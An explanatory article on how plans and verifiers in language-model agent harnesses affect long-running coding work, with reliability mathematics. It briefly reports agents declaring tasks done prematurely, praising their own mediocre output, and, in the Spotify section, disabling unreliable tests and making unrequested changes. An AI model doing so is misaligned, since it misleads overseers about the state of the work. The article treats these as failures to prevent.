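# How plans and verifiers change what language-model agents can do on their own

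## What are agent harnesses, plans and verifiers?

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, running inside software that lets it act. The model itself takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software, called the *harness* or sometimes the *scaffold*, runs commands, edits files, keeps notes, checks results and determines when the work stops. The best-known agents are coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A person types a request ("fix the crash when the search box is empty"), and the agent reads the project, changes the code and reports back, often after many steps that nobody watched.

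Two parts of a harness matter most when the work is long. A plan kept outside the conversation records what remains to be done, and a verifier tests the work and can send it back. Engineers have studied how much these let an agent do without *human steering* (goals, priorities, corrections, and the decision that the result is good enough), but mainly in software, where running a program can show within seconds whether it works. Findings from coding may carry over poorly to work that is harder to check, such as a market analysis.

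### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current directory, and finally the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to run something, such as a command that lists files. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

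The model never acts on the computer directly. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from 2026, follows one step through three layers of software. The model outputs a request to run pytest, a program that runs a Python project's tests. The harness checks the request against its permissions and passes it on, and the operating system runs the tests. The result, "2 failed, 14 passed", goes into the model's next input. Based on that result, the model may request to open the faulty file, edit it and run the tests again.

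An *attempt* is one run of an agent at one task, from prompt to submission. For the search-box bug, it starts with the bug report and ends with a changed file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and warns that results vary between trials, so an agent may fail a task it passed earlier. Careful experimenters therefore also do a *rerun*, repeating the same tasks with nothing changed, including the model and harness, to learn how much of a difference is chance. Anthropic also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

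Researchers compare more elaborate set-ups against a plain one called the *single-context run*. In this set-up, one agent works from one prompt in one continuous conversation, with no external plan or separate verifier, though it can still run commands and tests.

### When the job outgrows the conversation

The prompt grows with every step, so long jobs run into the limit of the model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. A few large source files and a long error log can fill much of this window, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

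Harnesses commonly make room in the context window in two ways. *Compaction* replaces the old conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. Forty messages about the search-box bug might shrink to a paragraph saying that the fault is in the query parser and that two tests still fail. A *context reset* ends the conversation and starts a new agent with an empty window and written notes, such as a progress file with the lines "login works, search still crashes, begin with the parser".

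Both lose information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to know in advance which text later steps will need. If the user asked at the start for prices to include tax and the summary leaves that out, the requirement is lost unless it is also recorded somewhere else.

### How long runs go wrong

Developers who let agents work for hours keep reporting the same few failures, one of which is trying to do everything at once. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes giving Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a one-line request to build a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt the whole application in one go and run out of context partway through. In the next session, it found a half-built, undocumented feature and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic application to work again.

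Agents also lose track of requirements. Their work becomes less coherent as the context window fills. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) write in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the summaries from compaction can also drift from what the user originally wanted.

Agents can also declare success too early. In the claude.ai example, a later session would see that much of the project already worked and announce that the job was complete. Some models also hurried to finish as they neared the limit of their context window, a behavior Anthropic's engineers nicknamed "context anxiety". It seems to have been limited to particular models. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finds it gone in Opus 4.5, while Prabaker and Wilson, who also work at Anthropic, place the change one model later.

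The last failure is that agents approve their own work too readily. In a March 2026 account of agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praised output that a person would have called mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer. The UT Austin slides cite a coding case from the software company LangChain in which an agent wrote a solution, reread it, judged it fine and stopped without running it. Prabaker and Wilson give the example of a button that looks finished but has nothing working behind it.

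Most of these reports come from companies that build agents or tools for agents. They describe what engineers noticed in their own runs and don't include counts, so they are good evidence that the failures happen but give little indication of how often.

### External plans and verifiers

An *external plan* is a list of work stored in a file or data structure outside the conversation, so that it survives compaction and resets. In Anthropic's claude.ai example, the first agent listed more than 200 features that the finished site should have and marked each as failing. Prabaker and Wilson give an example entry for a chat application. The feature is that a user can send a message in a channel. The steps are to open a channel, send a message, check that it appears, reload the page and check that it is still there. A final field, "passes", is set to "false".

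Keeping the plan as a list on disk should help prevent several failures. An agent that takes one entry at a time has less reason to attempt everything at once. The requirements remain available even if the conversation is lost, and an agent that sees 150 entries still marked as failing in a later session has little reason to declare the job done. But the agent doing the work can usually edit the list too, and a plan doesn't guarantee that an entry marked as passing really works.

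That is the job of a *verifier*, which is anything that judges the work and can reject it, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model with a list of criteria, or a compiler that rejects a program for passing text where a number belongs. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), by Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts these checks by what runs them. Checks run by ordinary code, such as tests and style checkers, take milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. Checks run by a language model are slower, cost more and vary from run to run, but they can catch problems that no test covers, such as a solution far more complicated than the problem requires.

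A verifier is most useful when it returns *grounded feedback*, which is information from running or measuring the work, such as "2 failed, 14 passed". A model's comment that "the code looks correct" is an opinion. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives an example from outside coding. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. A model acting as verifier can also give grounded feedback if it uses the program instead of only reading the code. In Anthropic's application-building harness, the judging agent opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would.

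Verifiers also make mistakes. A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it passes incorrect work. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty search will pass a search box that crashes on one.

### Tests in the loop, separate judges and hidden tests

Discussions of harnesses often run together three kinds of checking that do quite different jobs.

Even in a single-context run, an agent can run tests as it works, and the results go into its next prompt and inform its next edit. But the agent doesn't have to act on them. It chooses which tests to run, may have written them itself, and can stop while some still fail. Böckeler observes that people who give coding agents a lot of freedom mostly rely on AI-written test suites and some manual testing, and thinks this puts too much faith in the tests. If an agent has misread the request, its tests may well contain the same misreading as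 its code.

When a separate agent judges the work, that agent decides whether it is finished, rather than the builder. The judge has its own conversation and instructions, and it can send the work back. It may run the same tests as the builder. The judge is still a language model, and Anthropic found that it tended to be generous towards other models' output, but making a separate judge sceptical was far easier than making a builder critical of its own work. A harness can also enforce checking without a second agent. After the episode above, LangChain built a harness that required the agent to verify its work before declaring itself done.

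Hidden benchmark tests stand outside all this. They run after the agent has submitted its work, the agent never sees them, and their result goes into the researchers' score. The share of tasks whose final result passes them is the *pass rate*. An agent can therefore satisfy its own tests and a separate judge and still fail the task. In some experiments researchers deliberately give the agent the results of the hidden tests while it is working, to find out what a near-perfect verifier would be worth. This is *oracle feedback*, and a score reached with its help is not comparable with an ordinary pass rate. (The software that administers a benchmark is confusingly known as an "evaluation harness". It is separate from the harness that makes a model into an agent.)

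### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and the tests that already passed still do.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on technical tasks that they carry out from start to finish on a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks.

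The research organisation METR popularised time-horizon measurements, which express an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. As Prabaker and Wilson stress, task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent runs, so an agent that runs for twelve hours does not necessarily have a twelve-hour horizon.

Much of the research on harnesses uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose scores call for caution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in more than half. In one, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions,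 so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. High scores on this benchmark therefore partly reflect recall, and small differences between them deserve little weight.

### Where the idea and the name came from

The agent loop predates the terms now used to describe it. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up in Wikipedia, with each result going into the next prompt. In 2024 SWE-agent gave a model a set of commands designed for it to search, view and edit code. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits SWE-agent with the first experimental demonstration that the interface matters, since redesigning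 it substantially raised scores on SWE-bench with the same model. The survey also describes how attention shifted over these years from the wording of prompts, to the choice of what goes into the context window, to all the surrounding software, though all three remain in use.

The word "harness" was already in use in 2025, but "harness engineering" became a common name in February 2026. On 5 February, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) for the habit of responding to each mistake an agent makes by building something that prevents a repeat. He knew of no accepted term and offered to drop his if one existed. Six days later, OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), about a product for which agents wrote all the code, working from plans that the team kept as files alongside it. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, noted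 that the OpenAI post used "harness" only once in its text and suspected that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto.

The meaning of "harness" has not quite settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with a researcher who had asked people at a machine-learning conference what "harness" and "scaffold" meant and got conflicting explanations. Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the model's instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. The makers of Claude Code and Codex use "harness" for everything except the model.

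## How does a harness built around a plan and a verifier work?

In a harness for long jobs, agents pass work to each other mostly through files. One agent writes a list or a report to disk, and another reads it later, usually without seeing the conversation that produced it. To follow such a system, it helps to ask what each part reads, writes and may change. Anthropic published two designs, in November 2025 and March 2026, and a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory followed with Harness-of-Harness. The rules get stricter with each design, from instructions in a prompt to permissions that software enforces.

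### Anthropic's feature list

The November 2025 harness begins with an *initializer*, which runs once. It turns the user's short request into the list of failing features, creates the progress file and writes a script, init.sh, that starts the application. It then saves everything as the first entry in git, a program that keeps a project's history and can restore earlier versions.

A *coding agent* then takes over for as many sessions as the job needs. Each session starts with an empty context window, and Anthropic has the agent go through the same steps:

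1. Check which folder it is in, since it may edit files only there.
2. Read the progress file, the git history and the feature list.
3. Run init.sh and test the basics. For the copy of claude.ai, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a reply.
4. Choose the most important feature that still fails, and build only that one.
5. Test the feature in a browser with Puppeteer, a tool that lets the agent click and type as a user would.
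6. If the feature works, set its "passes" field to true, save the code in git and add a summary to the progress file.

The agent runs the basic test before any new work because the previous session may have left the application broken, and building on a fault would probably make it worse. Each session should also leave the project in a "clean state", which Anthropic defines as code that has no major bugs and is orderly enough for a developer to start on the next feature without tidying up first. If an edit goes wrong, the agent can use git to restore an earlier version.

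Anthropic added browser testing because, without explicit instructions, Claude would change the code, run small tests or send a request to the server, and miss that the feature didn't work for a user. Browser tools exposed bugs that weren't apparent from the code. But the agent couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs.

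The harness protects the plan only weakly. The prompt tells the coding agent to change only the "passes" fields in the list, and adds that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than Markdown, a format for ordinary text. But as Prabaker and Wilson point out, the format can't prevent a destructive edit. The coding agent also decides for itself whether a feature passes, so this harness has an external plan but no separate verifier. The harness's two agents have the same tools and standing instructions, and differ only in their first prompt.

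Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends most of this design: a special prompt for the first context window, a structured file of tests, a start-up script, progress notes and git.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

The March 2026 harness uses a separate agent to judge the work and another to write the plan. The *planner* expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. In one run, a one-sentence prompt asked for a program for making retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games. The planner turned it into 16 features over ten *sprints*, or blocks of work. Anthropic told the planner to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave out detailed technical decisions, since a mistake there would cause errors in all the later work. The planner does not revise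 the specification afterward. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the harness regularly puts the original text into the other agents' sessions as a reference.

A specification this general is hard to test against, so before each sprint the *generator*, which writes the code, and the *evaluator*, which judges it, agree in writing on what "done" will mean. The generator writes a file proposing what to build and how to check it. The evaluator reads the file and can object that the scope is too large, that a test is too weak or that an unusual case is missing. They exchange files until they agree, and then the generator starts on the code. Anthropic calls the agreement a *sprint contract*, and the one for the level editor had 27 criteria. Prabaker and Wilson argue that this detail helps when something fails, because the generator can tell from a precise criterion what to fix, whereas the evaluator's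 complaint tends to be broad if the criterion is.

The generator then builds the feature, reviews its own work and hands it to the evaluator. The evaluator opens the running application with Playwright, another browser-control tool, and works through the contract, checking the server and the database as well as the screen. It scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each score has its own minimum, and the sprint fails if any score is too low. After a failure, the generator receives a detailed report of what went wrong. In the game-maker run, the evaluator found, among other bugs, a logic error that affected the delete key and a mistake in how the server matched web addresses to functions. The second had passed the unit tests (tests of small pieces of code in isolation).

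The evaluator doesn't see how the generator reached its result. Anthropic's engineers tried passing on the generator's full record of its work, but preferred a structured hand-over because the generator's reasoning can pass on its mistaken confidence. The evaluator reports the defect and leaves the generator to find the cause. When Anthropic later used a stronger model, it dropped the sprints but kept the planner and the evaluator.

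### Harness-of-Harness

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts a larger loop around a complete coding agent, such as Codex, that already has its own harness. Each pass through the loop runs the agent three times, as planner, developer and tester. The model stays the same, but the prompt and permissions change with the role. An ordinary program called the Runtime enforces the permissions.

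Two things carry over from one loop to the next, the software and the evidence about it:

$$(A_{t-1}, E_{t-1}) \xrightarrow{\text{loop } t \text{ under } S} (A_t, E_t)$$

Here *S* is the user's specification, which stays fixed. *A<sub>t</sub>* is the *artifact* after loop *t*, meaning the code, settings and other files that make up the software, and *E<sub>t</sub>* is the evidence from testing it. At the start, *A*<sub>0</sub> is an empty workspace and there is no evidence. Inside each loop, the transition has three steps:

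$$D_t = \text{Plan}(S, E_{t-1})$$

$$A_t = \text{Develop}(A_{t-1};\, S, D_t)$$

$$E_t = \text{Test}(A_t;\, S, D_t)$$

In loop 5, for example, the planner reads the specification and the evidence from loop 4, then writes a development document, *D*<sub>5</sub>, that covers only this loop. The developer starts with the software from the end of loop 4 and implements the document. The tester examines the new version and writes the evidence that the planner will read in loop 6.

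The code alone doesn't fully show which features a tester has seen working, which faults are still open or why earlier loops made the changes they did. An agent given only the code would have to work this out again, and could easily break something that an earlier loop had tested.

The evidence is a list of claims, each with observations and a status. In Yan and colleagues' sample report on a game, one claim is that the player's input moves the character. Its status is "verified" because a replay shows the character moving left and right. Another claim is that completing the objective produces a visible result, but a screenshot shows the game ending without a result screen, so the tester records a gap. Claims with too little evidence also count as gaps. The planner for the next loop can then specify what to preserve (movement), what to fix (the missing screen) and what check to require (replaying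 the game to the end).

Each role's permissions follow from what it has to decide. The planner chooses the next piece of work but can't edit the software. Only the developer can edit it, so it's clear where every change came from. The tester gets a frozen copy that it can run and inspect but not alter, so it can't quietly repair a fault it should report, and all its observations concern the same version. The developer also tests its own work after each meaningful change, but only to decide whether the work is ready to submit.

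Yan and colleagues are less clear about whether the planner may read the code. In their main text, they give it read-only access so that its plans fit the project, but in their appendix, they prompt it not to inspect the code at all.

Each plan must also repair something and add something. The addition keeps development from becoming an endless series of local repairs to an incomplete product. It has to be small, so that the tester can check it and it disturbs little of what already works. The repairs keep known faults from accumulating as features are added. An abridged version of the planner's prompt allows at most three priorities per loop and puts serious faults ahead of new features. The list of things to preserve is meant to protect working features from later changes. During a 70-loop run that built a shooting game, 17 issues reopened because a later change broke something the tester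 had already verified.

### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify uses agents to change code across thousands of existing software components. Its engineers worry most about a change that passes the automated tests but is still wrong, because reviewers have trouble spotting one among thousands. The components also differ in how they are built and tested, and an agent that has to work this out every time uses up its context window doing so.

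Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a harness that gives the agent one general tool for verifying its work and hides the details of what the tool runs. When the agent calls the tool, the harness chooses verifiers based on the project's files. If it finds a file named pom.xml in the main folder, for instance, it starts the verifier for Maven, a program that builds Java projects. The verifiers handle formatting, building and testing. Many of them return only the most relevant error messages from the output. If everything passes, the agent gets a very short confirmation.

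The agent can call the tool at any time, but it can't skip the final check. Before the system opens a pull request (a proposed change for other engineers to review), the harness runs all the relevant verifiers again. With Claude Code, it does this through a *stop hook*, code that runs when the agent tries to finish. If a verifier fails, the pull request does not open and the user sees an error.

After the other verifiers finish, a language-model judge compares the changes with the original prompt. Spotify added the judge because some agents made changes nobody had asked for, such as reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. Ordinary tests are a poor way to catch disabled ones, which can't fail.

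Spotify's agent has narrow permissions. It can read the relevant code, edit files and call the verifiers, while other software handles pushing the code and talking to users on Slack. Spotify accepts the loss of flexibility because the narrow permissions make the agent more predictable and somewhat more secure.

### One invented feature, from plan to hand-over

The following example is invented and combines parts of these systems. Suppose that agents are building a note-taking application, and the plan contains this entry:

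```json
{
  "description": "A user can restore a deleted note",
  "steps": [
    "Delete a note",
    "Open the bin and click Restore",
    "Check that the note is back in its folder"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The generator proposes two criteria: a restored note must return to its folder, and its text must be unchanged. The evaluator raises the case where the user has deleted the folder as well, so the two add a third criterion that such a note must go into a folder named "Unsorted".

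The generator writes a Restore button and a function that removes the note's "deleted" mark. It also writes a test that deletes a note and restores it. The test passes, but it never deletes a folder.

The evaluator opens the application, puts a note in a folder named "Recipes", deletes both and clicks Restore. The note leaves the bin and appears nowhere else. The evaluator reports that criterion 3 fails and lists the clicks that led to the fault, but doesn't suggest a cause.

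The generator finds that the note still points to the deleted folder. Its first repair recreates "Recipes", which breaks an older test requiring deleted folders to stay deleted. Its second repair moves the note to "Unsorted". The evaluator then rechecks all three criteria, because the repair could have affected the two that passed before.

At the hand-over, the entry's "passes" field changes to true and the code goes into git. The progress file gets a few lines for the next session: "Restoring notes works. Notes without a folder go to Unsorted. Do not recreate deleted folders, because that breaks the folder-deletion test. The next task is emptying the bin."

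Mishra-Sharma (2026) observes in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* that without a record of failed approaches, later sessions retry them. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a timestamped log of each attempt, the bug the evaluator found, the fix and whether it worked. They also recommend a separate description of how the project is organised.

### Checks, changing plans and stopping

In a simpler system from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma had Claude write a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. One main agent worked for several days from a file of instructions that it could edit. Its verifier was CLASS, an established program that makes the same predictions, and its goal was to match CLASS to within 0.1%.

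Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a feature of the company's hosted agent service. The user writes a *rubric*, or list of criteria, and a grader with its own context window checks each version of the agent's work against it. In the example, the agent produces a spreadsheet that estimates the value of the retailer Costco.

| System | Who writes the checks | Can the plan change? | What ends the run |
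|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | The initializer | Only the "passes" fields | Every feature passes, in the coding agent's judgement |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Generator and evaluator, before each sprint | The specification stays fixed, and each sprint gets a new contract | The evaluator accepts the work |
| Yan and colleagues | Planner and tester, from the user's specification | The planner writes a new plan in every loop | A fixed number of loops |
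| Spotify | Mostly the project's own build and tests | There is no plan beyond the prompt | The verifiers pass, or the user gets an error |
| Mishra-Sharma | The agent, using CLASS as the reference | The agent may edit it | The agent states that it is done, or reaches a limit |
| Anthropic, hosted service | The user | The user can start a new outcome | The grader is satisfied, or the rounds run out |

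A model can misread the request when it writes a plan, just as it can when it writes tests. In the game-maker run, the planner made many product decisions for the user, and an evaluator that tests against the resulting specification has little basis for rejecting them. A rubric from the user avoids this problem, but the user has to know what to ask for. Anthropic recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because vague criteria produce inconsistent grades.

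A reference program such as CLASS provides a check that the agent didn't invent, but the agent may still choose which cases to check. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent compared its own program with CLASS at only one setting of the physical parameters, so it could miss errors that appeared at other settings.

Locking the plan makes it harder for an agent to drop a requirement that it can't meet, but it also locks in mistakes. Wilson recalls that the initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions can correct such mistakes, but it could also weaken its own target. Harness-of-Harness fixes the user's specification and rewrites only the plan for the next loop, which seems a sensible compromise when the user has written a good specification.

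An agent's own claim to have finished is the weakest signal for when to stop, because agents readily declare success. Mishra-Sharma suggests the *Ralph loop*, a technique from the developer Geoffrey Huntley. In this version, the harness sends the agent back to work each time it claims to have finished. The example command allows up to 20 rounds and ends sooner if the agent outputs "DONE", so an early stop still relies on the agent's claim, though after more prompting.

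A fixed limit is more predictable, but it doesn't show whether the work is good. Harness-of-Harness returns the version from its last loop even if the tester has just found new faults in it, so the user has to check the final evidence for faults. Anthropic's hosted service allows three rounds by default and at most 20. It reports "satisfied" when the grader accepts the work and "max_iterations_reached" when the rounds run out first.

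## Why would plans and verifiers raise the chance that an attempt succeeds?

The case for working in small, checked pieces starts from a calculation about long jobs. Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that all of them must succeed, and that an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. The whole attempt then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.9, a ten-step job succeeds 35% of the time, and a 100-step job succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about once in 38,000 attempts.

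Models sometimes follow this rule quite closely. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic operations, each of which used the previous result. The model got about 4.9% of individual steps wrong, so the formula predicts that 45% of the chains will be correct. In the test, 51 of 100 were. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves for how success falls as tasks get longer, and this kind of decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold or a cliff, where strong models stayed near-perfect up to some length and then failed.

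### What a perfect check would buy

Now add a verifier that is always right, and let the agent have up to *k* independent tries at each step. A step fails only if all *k* tries fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the whole job succeeds with probability

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

If *p* = 0.9 and the agent gets up to three tries at each step, each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and the 100-step job succeeds with probability about 0.90. The retries add little work because most steps pass the first time, so the agent needs only about 111 tries in total. If the verifier could check only the finished job, the agent would have to repeat all 100 steps until one run had no errors, which would take about 38,000 runs on average.

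A plan divides the job into steps small enough to redo, each with a result that can be checked. The verifier keeps a wrong result out of the next step, so errors don't accumulate. With a plan but no verifier, the chance of success stays at *p<sup>n</sup>*, where *p* is the chance that each of the *n* steps succeeds. If there is a verifier but no plan, the harness can only reject the whole job.

Checking every step isn't always the most efficient approach, since checks also use resources. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many steps an agent should take between checks if it returns to the last good result whenever a check fails. When errors are rare and a check uses as many resources as *c* model calls, the best interval is roughly the square root of *c* divided by the error rate. In their arithmetic test, the most efficient intervals among those they tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps for checks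 equivalent to 1, 4 and 16 calls, respectively. In a separate run with a check after every four steps, only 1 chain in 100 ended wrong, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. But the check was an ordinary program that could compute the right answer, and most jobs have no such program.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the verifier accepts correct work at rate *a* and wrong work at rate *b*, and that the agent retries until something passes. Each try can end in three ways. The agent produces correct work and the verifier accepts it, with probability *pa*. The agent produces wrong work and the verifier accepts that, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. Otherwise the verifier rejects the work and the agent starts again with the same odds. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

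$$r = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

and the job succeeds with probability *r<sup>n</sup>*. Zhao and colleagues prove an equivalent result, on the assumption that tries are independent and the rates are the same at every step.

A fairly good agent might get each step right with probability *p* = 0.9, and a fairly good verifier might accept correct work with probability *a* = 0.95 and wrong work with probability *b* = 0.1. Accepted work is then correct with probability 0.855 / 0.865, or about 0.988. Over 100 steps, this gives a success rate of about 0.31, compared with 0.00003 without a verifier and 0.90 with a perfect verifier and three tries per step. To reach 0.90, the imperfect verifier would have to accept under 1% of wrong work instead of 10%.

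More retries don't help, because the formula already allows as many as the agent needs. The agent retries only after the verifier rejects its work, and the remaining errors are in work the verifier accepted.

The same verifier does much worse with a weaker agent:

| Chance that a try is correct | Accepted work that is correct | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Average tries per step |
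|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.514 | 0.001 | about 10<sup>−29</sup> | 5.4 |

When each try has a 10% chance of being correct (*p* = 0.1), wrong tries outnumber correct ones nine to one, so even a verifier that rejects 90% of the wrong ones lets through almost as much wrong work as correct work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude more generally, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that an imperfect verifier limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used, so a weak model with unlimited tries may never match a single try by a strong one. In their coding experiments, the best number of tries was often below ten once they counted the harm done by wrong solutions that passed the verifier.

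Retrying can even make things worse when the agent cannot do a step at all. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that wrong work only has to pass the verifier once. If the verifier accepts wrong work 10% of the time, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%.

Some real verifiers are far less accurate than the one in the example. In a set of retail tasks, the verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) accepted 83% of correct results and 39% of wrong ones. It raised the share of correct results from 40% before the check to 58% among those it accepted. That is useful for a single decision, but a verifier with those rates, applied to 100 steps with *p* = 0.9, would give a success rate of about 0.6%. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) gave two small models another try only if their answer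 failed a set of public tests. Of the answers that passed, and so got no further try, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the final tests.

So far a false alarm has cost only another try. In a harness that edits existing work, it can also cause damage, because the agent may "fix" something that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, allows for this with four rates. The verifier catches a share *c* of errors, and the agent repairs a share *r* of those it catches. The verifier also raises a false alarm on a share *f* of correct steps, and the agent breaks a share *d* of those. (Here *r* is a repair rate, and *d* is Dastidar's *b*.) After one check, a step is right with probability

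$$p' = p(1-fd) + (1-p)cr$$

The check helps only if it leads the agent to fix wrong steps more often than it leads the agent to break correct ones, which means (1 − *p*)*cr* must be larger than *pfd*. It is more likely to harm an accurate agent, because most of that agent's steps are already correct and there are few errors to catch. Dastidar measured these rates on spreadsheet tasks in his company's product. The verifier caught about 20% of the wrong results, the agent repaired about 75% of those, and no false alarm did any damage. Rates like these would raise the success of a ten-step job with *p* = 0.95 from 60% to 65%. If the verifier also flagged one correct step in ten, and the agent broke a fifth of those, success would fall to 53%.

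### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely have a countable number of steps, so it is easier to measure their length in time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of fatal failure in each minute of the task, where a minute is a minute of skilled human work. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

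$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is *p<sup>n</sup>* with minutes in place of steps. *T*<sub>50</sub>, the agent's half-life, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is also METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. High reliability requires much shorter tasks, about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

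Ord tested the idea on METR's data from 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of a quarter, while the idea Ord tested implies a third. METR's own report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons across models.

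Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better, succeeding at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and still more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate at 12 hours would have been below 1%.

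In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

in which κ = 1 gives the constant hazard rate and a smaller κ means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. At κ = 0.6, an agent has about a 6% chance on a task ten times its 50% horizon, where the half-life model gives 0.1%. But the curve is worse for short tasks. The length at which the agent is 99% reliable falls from a seventieth of the 50% horizon to roughly a 1,200th.

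Ruiqi Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't support the conclusion that agents recover from mistakes, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Nearly all its successes on tasks that take several hours come from the easier kind, so the overall curve flattens even though the hazard rate is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

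METR's repeated runs of the same tasks give some information that the curve lacks. Ruiqi Zhao finds no evidence in them that the hazard rate declines within a task. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggest that the rate rises, as it would if errors compounded. Those results could also mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. For the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The half-life is a reasonable rough guide on present evidence, but how agents fail within a task is unsettled.

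### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the half-life model, every failure is final. Ryan Greenblatt rejects this assumption for easy-to-verify software engineering (SWE) tasks in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). If an agent is general enough and can keep noticing its mistakes and recovering from them, a longer task only gives it more mistakes to repair. Greenblatt concludes that such an agent's time horizon could be infinite. Progress should also speed up as agents approach that point, because each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last.

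The argument depends on the agent being able to check its work easily. The agent writes a test suite or a set of benchmarks, then puts a great deal of effort into improving its work against them. It may still make poor decisions, but the tests reveal many of them, and the agent can correct these in the next round of work. Errors in the tests themselves are a weak point, so Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write separate sets, or having the agent improve the tests as it goes.

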